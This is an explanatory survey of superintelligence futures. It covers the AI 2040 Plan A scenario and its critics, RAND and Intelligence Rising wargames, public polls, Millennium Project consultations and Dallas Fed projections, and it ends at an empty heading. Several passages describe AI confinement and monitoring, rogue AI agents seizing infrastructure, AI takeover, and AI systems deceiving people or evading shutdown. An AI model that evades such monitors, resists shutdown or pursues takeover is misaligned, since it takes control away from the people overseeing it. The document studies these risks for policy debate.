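The pause at expert level gives people time to use AI they don't yet trust. Alexander explains that safety in this period depends mainly on confinement:

- The connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying a system's files over them would take decades.
- AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything it does and report anything suspicious to people.
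- Researchers deliberately build some badly behaved systems, under very strict controls, to learn what such systems would try.

None of these measures would contain a superintelligence, so the plan forbids anyone to build one yet. Meanwhile, the confined systems study alignment. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of them thinking a hundred times as fast as people, doing 100 billion years of research every year. He thinks they could plausibly solve alignment within a few years, provided that they are honest. People would first have to verify that honesty, which is difficult because a false result from a clever system may look like a real one. In CFG's Loss of Control, capable AI also solves alignment quickly once it tries, but it does so to serve its own goals.

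The handover takes place in stages. Around 2040, once people are very certain that AI systems share their values, they give the systems what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Elected and appointed leaders continue to make ordinary policy. If a leader attempted a coup, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse to launch. People then hand over more institutions and equipment, until they can no longer shut the whole system down.

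Reversibility, the fourth principle, ends at this point. People keep control of policy only because the machines continue to allow it, like a government whose army has promised to obey. The argument for accepting this is that by 2040 a reckless human leader is the more likely danger, and machines proved trustworthy would be safer guardians. The argument is good if the proof is sound. Alexander adds that superintelligence could wait until 2100 if the AI systems wanted that long to be sure.

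The group describes machines that, after superintelligence, resolve whatever philosophical questions have answers and help human governments plan how to settle space. It moved this material, including the type of auction that would decide who gets how many galaxies, out of the main text because it feared putting off policymakers in Washington.

| Account | Path to superintelligence | Who ends up in control | What ordinary people do | Where the story ends |
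|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG, Cognitive Revolution | Two companies automate their research in 2028 | AI systems in practice, though they consult people | Care, create and do varied physical work, with a basic income | 2032 |
| CFG, Loss of Control | The same | One AI built by other AIs | Live comfortably in enclaves they can't leave | 2196 |
| *AI 2027*, race | One company keeps using a system it suspects | AI | Almost all die in 2030 | The mid-2030s |
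| *AI 2027*, slowdown | The company shuts that system down and builds safer ones | A small committee | Live well on government payments | About 2030 |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Governments pause in 2029 and 2035, then proceed from 2040 | AI systems hold the final safeguards, and people make policy | Live on the dividend, mostly without jobs | After 2040, with an epilogue on space |

The accounts become much less detailed as they go on. CFG covers the five years to 2030 in several pages, but the 164 years after the takeover in only a few short paragraphs. The later passages are not based on trends or expert judgement and are closer to Tegmark's stories than to a policy scenario.

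### Objections to Plan A

Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, considered 50% growth in one year close to "science fantasy". Even 50% over five years, or about 8.4% a year, would be extraordinary for a country as rich as the United States. Pethokoukis also doubted that people would accept such a collapse in employment. The AI Futures Project replies that it is confident AI would let governments build up enormous public funds but unsure of the exact figures, so its reply does not defend a dividend of $1 million.

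Other critics doubt that the plan is politically feasible. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "America would never do it" among the main criticisms and adds that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should reject the plan. A reader commenting on the plan's announcement argued that most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, and thought that a president who did accept the danger would take over the AI companies instead of leaving such power in private hands. The AI Futures Project, which announced the plan, doesn't claim that it is likely. Since August 2026 the group has also become more flexible about the order of events, suggesting that the United States might regulate its own companies first and invite China to follow. Kokotajlo argues that this would slow China as well, because Chinese developers build largely on American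 progress.

The group has compared Plan A with other courses the United States might take from early 2029. The table follows Hamamoto, and its third column gives the time from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over the world. Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, made the estimates in the third, fourth and fifth columns. The last column gives the range among five of the authors.

| Plan | American policy | Time to dangerous AI | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
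|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotage China's programme and use the extra time for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Leave the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

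On these figures, the chance that governments adopt Plan A and that it leads to a great future is about 1 to 6%. Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers, and his colleagues' estimates differ widely. Under Plan D, Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding a takeover at 10%, while Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, puts it at 55%. All five authors, however, consider Plan D the most likely course. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's view that even Plan A carries roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

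Some critics who fear AI more than the group does consider the plan too permissive. In the online discussion, one objected that if companies must publish their research, somebody may find a method so efficient that a superintelligence could run on modest hardware, which would make inspecting large data centres useless. This critic wanted to make spreading such knowledge a crime. The AI Futures Project replied that the plan does slow the search for better algorithms, and that restricting what researchers may discuss would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, added that if secrecy left only the American and Chinese governments knowing of such a method, each could use it without the other finding out.

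The more radical alternative is Plan S, which stops the development of more capable AI indefinitely. The AI Futures Project thinks Plan S might be better than Plan A, but prefers Plan A because it expects a complete ban to break down within about a decade, leaving people with less knowledge of alignment when the race restarted. Another participant answered that people could use the extra time to make themselves more intelligent and let wiser successors decide about superintelligence. The group replied that raising the intelligence of whole populations would take at least two generations, and that smarter people might build superintelligence sooner.

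## What happens when officials and experts play through an AI crisis?

*AI 2027* and *Plan A* specify what their committees and governments do. A tabletop game leaves those decisions to players, who take roles and respond to a crisis the organisers set. The method grew out of military wargaming, which researchers were already using to study nuclear catastrophe in the 1960s.

### How a tabletop game runs

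The organisers give each player or team a role, such as treasury secretary or the management of an AI company, and describe a situation. The players ask questions, argue and choose what to do. The story then moves forward by a week in some games and two years in others, and a new turn begins. After the last turn, everyone discusses what they would do differently. Players have to make decisions within a single future, whereas officials at the Canadian workshop that Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe discussed five futures in a day.

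In some games, an umpire works out the results of the players' choices by rules, dice or judgement, and players face the consequences of their mistakes. In others, the organisers have written the next stage in advance, and it happens whatever the players decide. According to Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, the simplest games take an hour or two and are good for collecting opinions, while a full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan.

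### One crisis from opening to end

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of short games called Infinite Potential. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one of these games, Robot Insurgency. The players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. A facilitator chairs the meeting as national security adviser. The session takes two hours and needs no preparation.

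The game opens in late 2025 or early 2026. A cyberattack has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

In all four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. Against terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. Against a rogue AI, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against a country while asking it for close cooperation, so players also looked for steps that would make sense in every case, such as strengthening defences around essential infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. They also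 wanted to switch off dangerous machines, but doubted that the government knew which ones they were or had the means to do it.

One game week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack by themselves. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they don't communicate. Every group wanted to strike back but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Every group also said it would need China's cooperation, which would be hard to get if the United States had spent the previous week preparing to fight China. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and internet networks it would need to coordinate anything.

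Two groups discussed what ordinary people should do, but neither reached agreement. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. In all four runs, some players wanted plans to keep AI research going during such an attack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI.

At the end, the facilitator asks the players to reconsider their first decisions. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to identify what the government could have done beforehand. The story stops there, so nobody finds out whether a counterattack would have worked.

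### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a game about the race to build advanced AI. Three of its facilitators looked back on 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical game had 8 to 12 players in four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and a large technology company from each country. A game takes about four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

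Each turn covers two years and runs as follows:

1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can invent freely, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep some of this secret.
3. The facilitator resolves all the actions at once. The results depend on each team's budget and its scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power (roughly, influence, military strength and hacking ability), and often on dice.
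4. New AI products cause problems such as disinformation, which reduce global stability unless a team deals with them.

Research moves up a "technology tree" with four levels. The top level is radically transformative AI, which includes AGI and would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll helps to decide whether the system is safe. Several teams often reach this level on the last turn. Each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If three teams each deploy a system with an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a safe outcome is only 0.8³, or about 51%.

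Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no overall rate of bad endings. They say that conflict and instability late in the game were "unfortunately common", and that players used nuclear weapons in a few games. They describe several causes:

- **Attacks by the side that is behind.** A team that expects to lose the race sees its rival's AI as a threat to its existence and attacks to stop it.
- **Theft.** A team with strong cyber power steals the leader's research late in the game, which reopens the race when there is little time left to negotiate.
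- **Cheating.** Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and at least one party usually broke it.
- **Neglect of safety.** Companies told governments that safety was important but put off the work themselves until they were about to deploy.

Games went better when governments cooperated early, or when players paused before anyone had built AGI and used the time to check that it would be safe. *Plan A* recommends much the same approach. The facilitators thought such caution might be less realistic. Even when players kept to an agreement, the game usually ended with a dice roll.

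In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the chance to delay. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew a good deal about AI risk. If about 40 games reached this choice and each were an independent test, this would suggest that the chance of such a delay is below about 7% per game, since at 7% there would be only about a 5% chance (0.93⁴⁰) of seeing none. That figure would apply to the game and not to real companies, because players near the end of a long session have no future to protect and may just want to see what happens.

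Other patterns owe something to the rules.

| What tended to happen | How the design encouraged it |
|---|---|
| Governments reacted too late | Companies race ahead by default unless governments act early |
| Teams deceived one another | The rules allow secret actions |
| Cyber power decided the late stages | It is one of the few resources with a score, and building it up is a way to win |
| China took over its AI companies more easily than the United States did | Facilitators made American nationalisation pass extra political or legal checks |
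| American elections upset earlier agreements | The US team faces an election every second turn, which the dice help to decide |

The designers may have built these features into the game because the world works that way, but playing the game can't confirm that it does. They made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would take rapid change seriously, and the faster pace proved more accurate. The game is less accurate about start-ups, which play little part in it but have produced much of the most innovative AI.

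Players usually portrayed China as more consistent than the United States and at least as careful about safety. Most players came from Europe and North America, and the facilitators were not sure this portrayal was accurate. Even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. The portrayal of China is better evidence of what Western players think of the country than of how its government would act.

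### RAND's other games

RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page claims "hundreds" of simulations. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report on economic and social disruption, covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026, typically with 10 to 16 players. RAND also drew on 26 games for a report on loss of control, and its European report covers 17. These numbers shouldn't be added because the reports overlap. For example, the two 26-game reports both include a scenario called Business and Civil Society.

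In nearly every economic game, players feared that AGI would eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could respond. They also expected income tax revenue to fall just as more people needed public support, and a few AI companies to become powerful enough to resist governments. The measures proposed include:

- continuous monitoring of the labour market
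- emergency spending, approved in advance, that starts when job losses pass a set level
- government teams that can test advanced AI without relying on its developers
- trials of shorter working weeks, basic income, national service and more jobs in care, before a crisis leaves no time to debate them

Players couldn't find a solution to competition with China. If the United States adopted AI quickly, it might worsen unrest at home, but if it slowed down, it might lose economic and military ground. The emergency spending would soften the effects of rapid adoption but wouldn't remove the competition driving it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on a scenario called Societal Warfare connects the two dangers, with China exploiting American anger about jobs lost to AI. Players concluded that China's propaganda worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because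 it was convincing.

In another scenario, Cyber Surprise, a new Chinese AI system repairs the country's computer networks so quickly that American spies start to lose access to them. A wave of cyberattacks then hits the United States and Taiwan. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter's account of six sessions, many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before it disappeared, though they couldn't be sure that China was behind the attacks. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted to work with China once they knew that a rogue AI was responsible. Much of this difference comes from the stories the organisers wrote.

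*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' own government had funded its developer. Nobody had agreed beforehand when such attacks would count as a national crisis, so officials spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. Then a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards for anyone to download, so pressuring the first developer no longer solved the problem.

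### What the games are evidence for

These games can reveal missing plans and unclear authority, and a few sessions are enough to find such gaps. If experienced officials can't say how the government would shut down infected robots, or when a cyberattack becomes a national emergency, somebody should work it out. A secret plan might exist, but it would be of little use if the people who needed it didn't know about it.

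Agreement among players is weaker evidence than it looks. In Robot Insurgency, every group asked for faster ways to identify an attacker, but this was almost guaranteed because the organisers had withheld the attacker's identity. Players could also ask for new capabilities without paying for them or giving up something else. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the game with some of these capabilities available, which would at least test whether having them changes players' decisions.

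The organisers also choose who plays. RAND looked for people whose offices dealt with AI or might be affected by it, and for others who had shown an interest in the subject. The four runs of Robot Insurgency had 50 players in total, 17 of them current or former government principals or staff. Eleven of those 17 played in the same session, and nine of the twelve players in another session were junior analysts. Of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, 19 were for university courses, other training courses or student groups, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common.

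The published findings summarize conversations. RAND's notetakers recorded needs that the discussion implied as well as those that players stated. For the 26 economic games, an internal AI tool combined the notes and people reviewed the result. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising also designed the game and wrote the analysis. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

None of this evidence can show how likely a crisis is. A rogue AI appeared in all four runs of Robot Insurgency because the researchers had written one into the story. The dates in that story have now passed without an attack on the same scale, which doesn't refute the exercise because RAND never predicted one. RAND's Rich Girven says the games bring structured feedback to a policy field that is still largely speculative. That feedback is useful for checking whether a plan makes sense to the people who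 would carry it out, but it comes from other players and the organisers' story, and both could be wrong about AI. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) rightly offers only hypotheses from the first few plays of Breakwater, a newer game about whether rivals would attack each other's AI programmes.

### Where play stops

RAND sets its Infinite Potential games 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are today. Robot Insurgency covers a single week. Intelligence Rising spans several years, but it usually ends when a team deploys radically transformative AI, and the facilitator then narrates what follows. Players in these games do not have to govern the retired investors Hanson describes or find a purpose for people in Bostrom's solved world.

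RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game that goes somewhat further, in which national leaders try to fit AGI into their societies. But the game deals with AGI, not superintelligence, and is mainly about relations between countries.

A game about life with superintelligence would need an umpire who could decide what the superintelligence does. Vinge raised the same difficulty about all predictions beyond the singularity. The designers of Intelligence Rising avoided a milder version of it by making AI advance quickly, partly so that the story would end while the world's governments and their rivalries were still familiar.

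## What do the public and large consultations expect and want?

RAND's games were for people whose work touches on AI or who had shown an interest in it, which leaves out most of those who would have to live with superhuman AI. Pollsters and futurist organisations have asked wider groups, using representative polls and open consultations. A representative poll estimates what a whole population thinks, usually from quick answers to questions that many respondents have never considered. An open consultation gives people time to comment and change their minds, but its percentages describe only those who chose to take part. With either method, people may expect the opposite of what they want.

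### Do Americans want superintelligence?

The most detailed evidence comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" means systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. They also read that companies including OpenAI and Meta intend to build it, that proponents expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks. Thirty per cent said nobody should ever develop it. Another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Only 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

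*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's summary of the survey, puts support for the status quo at only 5%. That figure covers people who chose "as quickly as possible" but leaves out the roughly 11% who chose normal business processes, arguably a better description of the status quo. The institute works to reduce extreme risks from technology, so it has an interest in the lower number.

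Other American pollsters have asked about bans and pauses. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports a 2023 YouGov poll. Two articles from Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cover polls from 2026. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a Data for Progress survey, and *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports a Politico poll.

| Poll | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
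|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 (Vox) | 1,118 Americans | Regulation that aims to prevent superintelligence | 63% in favour |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | 2,000 adults | How superhuman AI should be developed | 30% never, 34% only once confirmed safe, 16% on normal business terms or faster |
| Data for Progress, 2026 (Common Dreams) | Over 1,300 likely voters | A bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% in favour, 25% against |
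| Politico, 2026 (Common Dreams) | Americans | Whether to pause or continue work on more advanced models | 48% pause, 31% continue |

The first three majorities are similar in size, but the questions differ too much for the results to show a trend. The 2026 bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban and defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognition and resists attempts to shut it down. Someone could support banning such a machine and still welcome one that people can switch off.

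Few Americans want to give up AI altogether. In a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most wanted companies to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Satisfying both would be hard without a verified agreement of the kind *Plan A* describes.

The choice of question also depends on who pays for the poll. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A month later, an advocacy group funded mainly by industry figures, including OpenAI's president, publicised its own poll. Idaho Business Review's *Americans hold favorable views on AI benefits despite concerns* (2026) reports that the group concluded the public is "quite optimistic" about medical breakthroughs and economic growth. Both sides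 could have found support in the 2025 survey, in which 67% considered solving major scientific problems a good reason to build superhuman AI and 66% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to.

### What Americans expect

In the same survey, 67% thought that somebody will develop superhuman AI, and only 23% thought that governments or technical obstacles will prevent it. Since 64% opposed building it on present terms, at least 31% both opposed this and expected superhuman AI to arrive. Many people therefore expect to live with a technology they would have restricted or banned, although their expectation is poor evidence about whether or when it will arrive.

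Most pollsters ask about AI in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 17% of Americans expect AI to affect their country positively over the next decade, while 42% expect negative effects. In a poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 70% thought AI was likely to reduce the number of jobs. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 65% saw a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs, and 62% saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without it (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). GO-Science and the Canadian workshop identified a similar worry by consulting experts, and it seems to be just as common among the general public.

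Estimates of how many people fear extinction vary widely, mainly because pollsters offer different answer choices. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction. In Politico's, 63% rated the risk anywhere from moderate to certain.

Quinnipiac's pollsters also asked people who should read their medical scan if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at the task. 81% wanted an AI and a human to read it together, 14% wanted only the human, and 3% only the AI. A computer scientist at the university attributes this to a lack of trust in AI. Wanting both is also sensible because a disagreement between them could prompt another test.

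Human control of AI has wide public support, but the term is unclear. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half rate technological innovation as highly, and slightly fewer rate competition with China that highly. Some respondents might count even the rubber-stamping in GO-Science's Take-Off scenario as human control, while others would want people who understand a decision well enough to refuse it.

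### The Millennium Project's panels

All these polls are American. The Millennium Project, a network of futurists with more than 70 local groups, has consulted far fewer people than the polls did, but in 65 countries. Its *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* describes a three-phase study that covers first the issues, then possible rules, then scenarios to 2035.

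For the first phase, the project collected the views of 55 "AGI leaders" on 22 questions. Its staff interviewed only about 25 of them. According to a presentation by The Millennium Project (2023), the staff took the other leaders' views from other material. Sam Altman's, for example, came from YouTube and OpenAI's blog.

The second phase was a Delphi study, in which participants answer questions, read one another's answers and then revise their own. Delphi studies usually run in separate rounds, but this one used a single online questionnaire that stayed open for about six weeks at the end of 2023, and people could return to it as often as they liked. The Millennium Project posted the access code on its website, so anyone who found the page could join. Its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) records that 338 people signed in and 229 answered at least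 one question. Later summaries describe a survey of 335 people, a number that must include many who answered no questions.

Participants were asked which design concepts a UN agency should require when it certifies national licences for AGI, and they scored each one out of 10. The ability to turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules received a 9 or 10 from 70% of them. Only 29% scored software inside every AGI that lets authorities audit it continuously that highly, but the project still recommends it. The project also recommends that AGI respect the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction, which begin with a rule against harming people, although many of his stories are about how the laws go wrong.

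Participants then judged how effective five forms of global governance would be.

| Form of governance | Rated effective or very effective |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and campaign groups, assisted by narrow AI systems | 51% |
| A UN agency for AGI that shares tasks with existing UN bodies and the World Trade Organization | 47% |
| AGI that nobody owns, arising from many developers | 45% |
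| The most powerful chips held in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% |

A spread of ten percentage points among at most 229 volunteers is too small to pick a winner. The ratings also measure what participants expected to work, so someone could rate supervised chip centres highly and still dislike the idea. The earlier questions assumed there would be a UN agency, so people who opposed one could only give low scores or object in the comments. One participant commented that they believed more in private competition than in public regulation.

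The study contains little about life after superintelligence. It concentrates on regulating AGI beforehand, because the project team doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence directly. One participant raised the subject unprompted. He put the chance of a singularity within six years at 90% and thought, much as Kurzweil does, that people would most probably blend with the machines.

A council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly later asked the project's head, Jerome Glenn, to form and chair an expert panel on AGI, whose members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The panel's report gives the views of those few experts, and the Delphi participants did not vote on it.

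The project also holds online conversations in which people agree or disagree with short statements. *Recursive Public* describes a similar exercise on AI governance with more than 1,000 people, many of them recruited by earlier participants. They reached firm consensus, meaning at least 70%, on 307 of 389 statements. This high total may partly reflect the method, because people tend to recruit others who think as they do, and short statements of principle are easier to accept than rules that involve trade-offs.

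Elon University in North Carolina has asked technology specialists more personal questions. In a 2023 canvassing, run with the Pew Research Center, a small majority expected that AI systems in 2035 would not let people easily control most of their AI-assisted decisions. In 2025 the university asked specialists how AI would change human beings by 2035. They expected more harm than good to most of the traits it listed, including people's sense of agency and purpose. Neither group was a random sample, even of specialists. Their answers also describe what they expect rather than what they want, and many of them hope to be wrong.

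### Futures written by futurists

David Wood, a British futurist who also wrote one of the Millennium Project's scenarios, hopes that his own best-known scenario will prevent itself from coming true. Wood (2024), in *Dateline*, imagines the last working AI on Earth looking back from 1 January 2036 at how humanity ended:

1. People ignore real warnings, such as the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which pilots could not regain control from faulty software.
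2. They then ignore invented ones. In 2028 a group opposed to technology uses a hacked AI to design a virus that kills nearly a billion people, and a year later a cult almost starts a nuclear war.
3. Campaigners for AI safety obtain pledges from governments, but secretive developers ignore them and race ahead.
4. The climate tips into a new state, and attempts to repair it with AI leave some regions worse off. The quarrel leads to biological attacks, then to malware, and finally to the launch of nuclear weapons that nobody knew were connected to faulty AI systems.

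People cause most of this disaster themselves. In a world that has stopped cooperating, machines with access to weapons could remove humanity without planning to, unlike Bostrom's paper-clip maker.

Wood's approach differs from a policy exercise such as GO-Science's mainly because he began with the ending rather than a list of uncertain factors. He wrote one future, included mistakes he wants people to avoid, and finished with his recommendations. He didn't claim to cover the range of plausible outcomes. An official can't use the story to compare two policies, but can use it as a source of questions, such as which weapons are already connected to software that nobody fully understands.

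A worldbuilding contest run by the Future of Life Institute in 2022 had the opposite bias. Entrants had to describe a world in 2045 where AGI had existed for at least five years and where they would like to live. Their hopeful entries are therefore not evidence that a good outcome is likely.

Wood also ran an open survey, Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, which he says is not an opinion poll. He invited anyone who believed they had good insights, let them revise their answers, and published the comments he thought would most improve the debate. One question asked for the probability that an incident involving AI would rapidly kill at least a billion people within ten years of AGI's creation. Another asked whether a single dominant AGI would be safer than many that keep one another in check. Several participants preferred many because one AGI would be a single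 point of failure, but another expected many to be harder to control.

Some of the survey's questions would not suit an opinion poll. For example, the answer options for when AGI will arrive jump from 50 years to "beyond 2200", so someone who expects it in 2120 has no good answer. This matters less in a survey that collects arguments, but it would make any percentages misleading.

### Who decides which futures people discuss?

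Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, argues that the leading AI companies define the future that everyone else discusses. He compares two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and finds the same four moves in both:

- Each author distances himself from prophecy and then prophesies. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, before predicting that AI could double the human lifespan.
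- Each presents AGI as the next step in a long history. Altman's sequence runs from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age", as though no company had chosen the destination.
- Each admits to risks but doesn't let them change the optimistic conclusion.
- Each leaves out his company's commercial interests, so that the company seems to act for humanity.

On this view, the essays omit futures in which development is slower or done by other institutions, rather than arguing against them, and readers may not notice the omission.

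Barkett studied only two essays and acknowledges that he has no evidence of how readers responded. The polls provide some, though they were not designed to. If the companies wanted to persuade Americans to welcome superintelligence, they have mostly failed. Respondents to the 2025 survey also ranked technology companies fourth among those who should decide whether and how to develop it, behind scientific organisations and government regulators. Only the people who knew least about current AI ranked the companies first.

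Two-thirds of Americans expect superintelligence, so the companies may have had more success in making it seem inevitable. But people could have reached that view by watching AI improve, and respondents had just been told in the survey that large companies intended to build it.

The criticism is strongest on the choice of subject. Pollsters ask about superhuman AI largely because companies have announced that they will build it. They ask how fast it should be built, under whose rules, or whether it should be built at all, but seldom what people would rather have instead. The Millennium Project's 55 leaders included the heads of OpenAI, Google and DeepMind, but also some of their sharpest critics. One of those critics, Yudkowsky, suggested the supervised chip centres. The companies' message has also changed. The Los Angeles Times notes that by October 2026 even leaders of frontier companies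 were calling for a slowdown, an option that Barkett could not find in the essays of 2024.

Small groups other than companies also influence the discussion. The institute that published the 2025 survey also ran the worldbuilding contest and, according to The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026), helped pay for the first phase of that project's study. Wood contributed his survey results to the same study. These organisations disagree with the companies about many things, but they also choose the questions, and most start from the belief that AGI may arrive soon. Barkett's complaint that people in poorer countries are shown benefiting from the future but never shaping it also applies to much of these organisations' work.

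### The limits of asking everyone

Wider consultation can also go wrong, because a meeting can easily spend all its time on problems that everyone already understands. In Wood's story, the United Nations holds a huge assembly in 2025 called "AI: the people decide". Delegates declare their support for justice and opposition to bias and job losses, but hardly anyone discusses the dangers of the next generation of AI. Developers who want no restrictions are delighted. Wood is unfair to the delegates, whose concerns are real.

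Many members of the public lack relevant facts. In the 2025 survey, just under half knew that AI can already deceive people, and even fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down. Among those who scored well on the survey's quiz about AI, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored badly. The quiz gave points for knowing about dangerous abilities, so people who follow news about AI risk were bound to do better, which makes the gap weak evidence that knowledge makes people cautious. Respondents who work in AI were less cautious, and 52% of them supported unrestricted development.

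Experts' knowledge of AI is also incomplete. Barkett points out that citizens' panels on subjects such as nuclear waste can weigh known advantages and disadvantages, whereas AI developers can't say precisely what they are building. He wants public forums designed for that uncertainty but doesn't say what they would look like.

People can say whether they want machines to make their decisions, or insist on an off switch, without technical knowledge, but they need it to judge whether the switch would work. One Delphi participant warned that abruptly turning off an AGI could be destructive and that an attacker might use the switch as a weapon. The participant suggested shutting down parts of the system instead. In GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario, some AI systems evade shutdown even though they are far from superhuman. A government could therefore provide the off switch that 86% of voters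 ask for and still be unable to turn the machine off.

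## How do official economic projections treat the same possibility?

Two-thirds of Americans in the 2025 survey expected someone to build superhuman AI. Economists who project national income and government debt seldom mention the possibility, and their central projections for the 2030s show ordinary growth. But two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas have included a singularity in a chart.

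### The Dallas Fed chart

*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, 2025) plots American output per person from 1870 to 2024 and extends it to 2050 in four ways. One line continues the historical trend of about 1.9% a year, and another adds 0.3 percentage points to productivity growth for ten years. A third shows a benign singularity, in which machines can produce everything and scarcity ends. The last shows human extinction, after machines overtake people and turn malevolent.

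Wynne and Derr label both extreme lines on the chart hypothetical and write that there is "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either. They also state that the views are their own, not those of the Dallas Fed or the Federal Reserve System, so the chart is not a Federal Reserve forecast of a singularity.

The table shows how far apart the possibilities are. The 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points are the low end, median and high end of a range from Goldman Sachs. The last row, which is not on the chart, uses the growth rate from an extreme scenario that the Anthropic Institute published in 2026.

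| Growth in output per person | Level in 2050, as a multiple of 2024 | Compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% a year | 1.63 | – |
| 0.3 points more for ten years | 1.68 | 3% higher |
| 1.5 points more for ten years | 1.89 | 16% higher |
| 3.0 points more for ten years | 2.18 | 34% higher |
| 15% a year throughout | 38 | 23 times as high |

Wynne and Derr consider the 0.3-point case more reasonable than either extreme and describe the resulting gain of a few thousand dollars per person as "not trivial but not earth shattering either". They don't explain why they chose the low end of the range rather than the median, which would give a gain about five times as large.

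Output per person is also a poor measure of both extremes. It is undefined if nobody is left alive. In the benign case, machines might supply many goods almost free, and GDP would miss much of the benefit because it counts goods at their market prices. Evidence is indeed lacking, but the record since 1870 could not have supplied any, because no economy has ever contained machines more capable than people.

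### What the Congressional Budget Office assumes

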